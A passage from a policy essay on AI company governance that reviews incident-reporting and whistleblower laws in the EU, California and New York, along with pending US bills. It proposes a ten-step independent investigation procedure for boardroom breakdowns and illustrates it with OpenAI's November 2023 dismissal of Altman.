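| EU code of practice | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish the report |

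*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so it excludes near misses. Near misses are an important source of warnings in aviation and other high-risk fields.

### Would a boardroom crisis count?

None of these rules makes the removal of a chief executive a reportable incident. New York comes closest, though not by design, because it requires large developers to file a statement listing their owners, addresses and contact people, and to update it when the information changes materially. A privately held company would have to report a chief executive's departure only if the departure changed one of those details.

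Overriding a safety committee is different, because it can break the law without the company having to report it to the state attorney general. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and what internal governance ensures that it does. If a framework requires the committee's approval and the chief executive releases the model without it, the company has violated the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York.

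The rule also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a company that never writes down who can veto a release can't easily break its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53. Seven of the twelve companies they studied scored zero on involving internal auditors, who might notice if an executive skipped a step.

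Both states also forbid materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban could cover a public claim that a committee had approved a model when it hadn't. These laws less clearly cover a false statement made privately to the directors, which was the main complaint at OpenAI in 2023.

### Protection for whistleblowers

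SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

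That burden of proof matters because motives are hard to establish. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may decide not to risk raising objections.

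Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company, with monthly updates on any investigation. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but it doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. A complaint about a chief executive should therefore reach the rest of the board. This is the most useful rule in current AI law for governance breakdowns, although it covers only complaints about catastrophic danger or violations of the act.

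Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for the protections. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists changes that include removing contractors and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Employees who don't qualify still have California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking to the government or within the company, so "illusion" is too strong. But an employee who seriously doubts an executive's honesty may not be able to name a law that the executive has broken.

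New York's act has no whistleblower section. The EU's AI Act applies a general whistleblower directive to reports of violations. The directive can protect people who go public, for example if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

California law doesn't seem to protect disclosures to private safety groups, and Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer whom Nolan quotes, thinks it probably shouldn't. His view is reasonable because a private group may have no duty to keep secrets and no legal responsibility for the consequences of a leak. But Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers exposed the risks of self-policing.

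A narrower rule could address much of both concerns. It would protect employees who give an outside evaluator information about the subject of its evaluation, provided the company invited the evaluator and the evaluator agreed to confidentiality. Someone who sent model designs to a group of their own choosing would not be protected. Such a rule might have helped Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact at OpenAI, depending on what he shared.

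### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group of House members introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send reports to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, explains that three of the Act's four reporting triggers wouldn't require any harm. For example, a developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

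But the officials receiving these reports would have no power to demand documents or testimony. The bill also omits an earlier draft's industry-wide whistleblower protections, which employees couldn't sign away. Yet it would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including those in California and New York.

Other bills differ mainly in ambition. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's bill would require dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to be reported to the Secretary of Commerce, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Senator Markey's proposed investigation board would have subpoena power,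 but its remit would not cover boardroom disputes.

In October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight exists, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

### Who investigates AI incidents now

The best numbers come from *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which examined 1,060 incidents in a public database and found that 357, about a third, had been investigated. Regulators and other government bodies investigated 220 incidents, the media 77 and AI companies 72. These total more than 357 because some incidents had several investigators.

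Companies made public statements about 489 incidents, almost seven times as many as they were known to have investigated. They often didn't publish the results of their investigations. For example, the head of the design company Figma ordered a review of an AI feature suspected of copying existing designs, but the company never fully disclosed the findings.

These figures probably understate internal investigations, because the database relies on news reports and other public sources. A language model also did most of the classification. It matched human judgement 87% of the time on what had happened but only 79% on who had done it, so the gap between the media and the companies is too small to mean much. Regulators' large lead is more reliable.

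Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, found no sign of EU-style incident reporting in 82.9% of the cases where they thought it should apply. This is weak evidence of non-compliance, because their 480 incidents go back to 2020, long before companies had such a duty, and reports to regulators are normally confidential. They also found that companies had detected only 24 of the incidents through internal monitoring. That finding is more informative, though the database may omit problems that companies caught and fixed without disclosing them.

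They also found that compliance with the EU's monitoring rules was 87.5% when companies had detected the problem themselves and 5.3% otherwise. Much of this gap may come from the method, because they used how an incident was detected as part of their evidence of compliance.

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) sorted the responses described in thousands of news articles about AI incidents. They had to add a category for avoidance and denial to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk. They didn't check whether companies did what they had announced. All of this research concerns harm from AI systems, so we can't use it to estimate how often boards investigate their own executives.

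### Ten steps for a standing procedure

A company could voluntarily adopt most of a standing procedure in its bylaws and contracts. A legislature could require large frontier developers to have one. The table shows how much of such a procedure already exists in law.

| Step | Closest rule or precedent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger events | Form 8-K, which covers departures of chief executives | Law for US-listed companies, but no investigation has to follow |
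| 2. Preservation of evidence | US courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit | Partly law |
| 3. Outside appointer | Section 166 reviews | Law for UK financial firms; a proposal for AI companies |
| 4. Published terms of reference | METR's right to describe its terms at OpenAI | Voluntary |
| 5. Protection of witnesses | SB 53 and the EU directive | Partly law |
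| 6. Written report | Section 166 reviews; the *Zapata* test in Delaware | Law in those settings; a proposal here |
| 7. Right of reply | Maxwellisation | Law for UK public inquiries; a proposal here |
| 8. Deadline | The incident-reporting deadlines in AI laws | Law for first notices; a proposal for full reports |
| 9. Checked redactions | SB 53's duty to explain redactions | Law for published safety documents; the outside check is a proposal |
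| 10. Follow-up | The US Transportation Secretary must answer crash investigators' recommendations within 90 days | Law in US transport; a proposal here |

The triggers should be events that people can recognise without first agreeing on who is to blame:

- the board removes the chief executive, or the chief executive resigns under pressure;
- the company releases a model without an approval that its own rules require;
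- the company dismisses someone who checks its safety or works with its outside evaluators;
- two directors, or the chair of the safety committee, state in writing that they can't rely on what executives tell them.

Not every trigger should lead to a full investigation. The appointer could have ten working days to decide whether there is a credible basis for suspecting a breakdown, the same low standard that Delaware uses when shareholders ask for company records. The decision shouldn't depend on whether a complaint contains anything new, which was the test in Enron's first inquiry.

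The company would have to preserve evidence within 24 hours, before the appointer makes that decision. The preservation order should cover personal phones and suspend automatic deletion, since Sutskever sent his memo about Altman as a disappearing email. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of oversight structures, approvals and the routes for escalating concerns. Investigators who start with a model's logs can easily forget these records.

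Who appoints the investigator matters most. The FCA could pick Promontory without asking RBS for names, and AI companies need an appointer with similar freedom. A state attorney general could maintain a list of investigators and have a retired judge choose from it. The company would pay the investigator, but it couldn't end the contract or withhold payment because it disliked the findings. A company could also voluntarily give the judge this role by contract, though its board could later try to cancel that contract. NASA's experience suggests that the company shouldn't write the plan alone.

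The investigator would publish the terms of reference within a month, along with anything the company had asked to exclude. The terms should cover what executives told the directors as well as whether the directors followed the rules. If the investigator later needed to widen the scope, the appointer rather than the board would decide whether to allow it.

Witnesses need both confidentiality and protection from their employer. The company would promise in writing not to punish anyone for speaking honestly to the investigator, and executives under investigation couldn't sit in on interviews or find out who had talked. But if a witness's account was the only evidence for an accusation, the accused would have to learn enough to answer it. The investigator would tell witnesses about this exception before the interview.

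Every director would receive the same written report, and anyone it criticised would first have 21 days to respond, the period Andrew Green thought generally sufficient. The draft could be due 120 days after the trigger and a public version after 180. WilmerHale finished in about three months, so these deadlines are not unrealistic. US crash investigators take longer. The National Transportation Safety Board adopted its recommendations on the January 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan airport two days short of a year after the crash, according to dates in an NTSB letter. An investigator who needed more time could take it but would have to publish the reason.

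SB 53 provides a good list of acceptable grounds for redaction: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal requirements. A company can't redact its published safety documents merely to avoid embarrassment, and it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The standing procedure would also have someone from outside the company compare the redacted version with the original, as Green compared the FCA's summary with the RBS report.

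The board would then have 90 days to accept or reject each recommendation in public, and the investigator would return after a year. This would be useful even if the investigator couldn't enforce the recommendations. In a February 2026 letter, the NTSB (2026) told Congress that a proposed aviation bill wouldn't carry out many of the agency's recommendations on the Washington collision, including one on collision-warning technology. Legislators could ignore the letter, but they couldn't claim that the investigators supported the bill.

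### November 2023 under the procedure

OpenAI's directors could have used the procedure before dismissing Altman. After Sutskever sent them his memo, any two of them could have started it by declaring that they couldn't rely on the chief executive. An investigator would then have secured the messages and interviewed Murati, the source of most of the memo's screenshots, and Jason Kwon, who could have said what the legal department had decided about the safety review.

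OpenAI's directors might not have used a standing procedure. Sutskever feared that Altman, the chief executive, would defeat any challenge he heard about, so the procedure would have had to begin without his knowledge. Even then, a few interviews could have alerted him. The board would therefore have kept its power to suspend or dismiss him immediately, and it might still have dismissed him on 17 November.

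That evening, the board could have announced that an outsider would investigate and publish a report by the middle of May. This would have given Microsoft and the employees something more useful than one sentence about candour. I doubt it would have kept Altman out, and his return as chief executive is probably the decision it would have changed least. Within days, most of the staff threatened to leave, and no investigator could have reported in time.

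The negotiations over his return would have changed more, because the two sides wouldn't have had to agree on who would oversee the review, and Altman would have had no reason to text Nadella about it. Taylor and Summers could still have joined the board, but they would have waited for the report instead of overseeing the review. By early December, employees would have known that their interviews were going to someone who didn't work for OpenAI.

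The public terms would have included a specific question, such as whether Altman gave the directors and executives accurate information about safety checks. The investigator could have asked Altman and Kwon to respond to Murati's account and looked for messages from the time. A clear answer either way would have been more useful to the board than the finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

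The draft would have been due in mid-March 2024, about a week after Altman actually rejoined the board. The directors would have postponed the vote on his return until they had all read the final report, including replies from Altman and from Toner and McCauley. They might still have voted for him unanimously. But a director who joined in 2025 could have read their reasons, and the public wouldn't have had to wait until 2026 for a lawsuit to bring out Murati's account.

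Under the procedure, an investigator would also have examined the old board's conduct, asking why the directors hadn't checked Sutskever's sources and how they came to discuss a merger with Anthropic that weekend. Altman's supporters would have had good reasons to want such a report too.

### Objections to the procedure

A written report could help people sue the company by showing them whom to question and which documents to request, and directors have a duty to consider that risk. Congress could reduce it by keeping these reports out of damages suits, as it did for the crash investigators' reports. A company that adopted the procedure voluntarily wouldn't have this protection. It could only limit the risk by having the investigator report facts without deciding legal liability.

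The company could also lose legal privilege. An independent investigator isn't the company's lawyer, so interviews and findings wouldn't normally be privileged, though the company could still hire its own lawyers and keep their advice confidential. If the investigator needs to see earlier legal advice, sharing it could waive the privilege. US banking law lets banks give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing protection against anyone else. AI companies would need a comparable law, or a court order like WorldCom's. Otherwise, the investigator would have to work without those documents and list them in the report.

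Defamation law is a modest obstacle. True statements are protected, and in the US a famous chief executive would usually have to prove that the investigator knew a damaging claim was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. The right of reply would catch many mistakes before publication. Junior employees have more to lose and are less able to defend themselves in public, so the report should omit their names unless readers need them to understand what happened.

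Trade secrets and security justify removing some passages, but seldom a whole report. An investigator can put technical details in a confidential annex, as the FCA told Promontory to do. Some cases will be hard, such as when a safety committee objected to a model because of a dangerous ability the company hasn't disclosed. The outside reviewer might then have to accept a vague sentence in the public report and give the full version only to a regulator.

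I worry more about the effect on directors. If they expect an investigator to read their messages, they may write less down or avoid raising half-formed suspicions. Confidential interviews help only partly, because directors would still know that their emails could appear in a report. Secrecy hasn't guaranteed candour either. OpenAI's old board had no such procedure, and Sutskever still chose disappearing messages. But nobody has tested this on AI companies, and the procedure may make directors somewhat less frank.

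Finally, people could misuse investigations to attack their opponents. Two directors who had lost an argument over strategy might claim that they no longer trusted the chief executive, or an executive might provoke an investigation of a troublesome safety team. The ten-day screening would stop the weakest complaints, and the investigator could report that a complaint was made in bad faith. Requiring two directors also makes it less likely that a personal feud would start an investigation. These safeguards would not stop a determined majority, or an elected attorney general who wanted a tough investigator for political reasons. A retired judge, not the attorney general, should therefore make each appointment, and the company should be able to challenge a conflict of interest in court without stopping the preservation of evidence.
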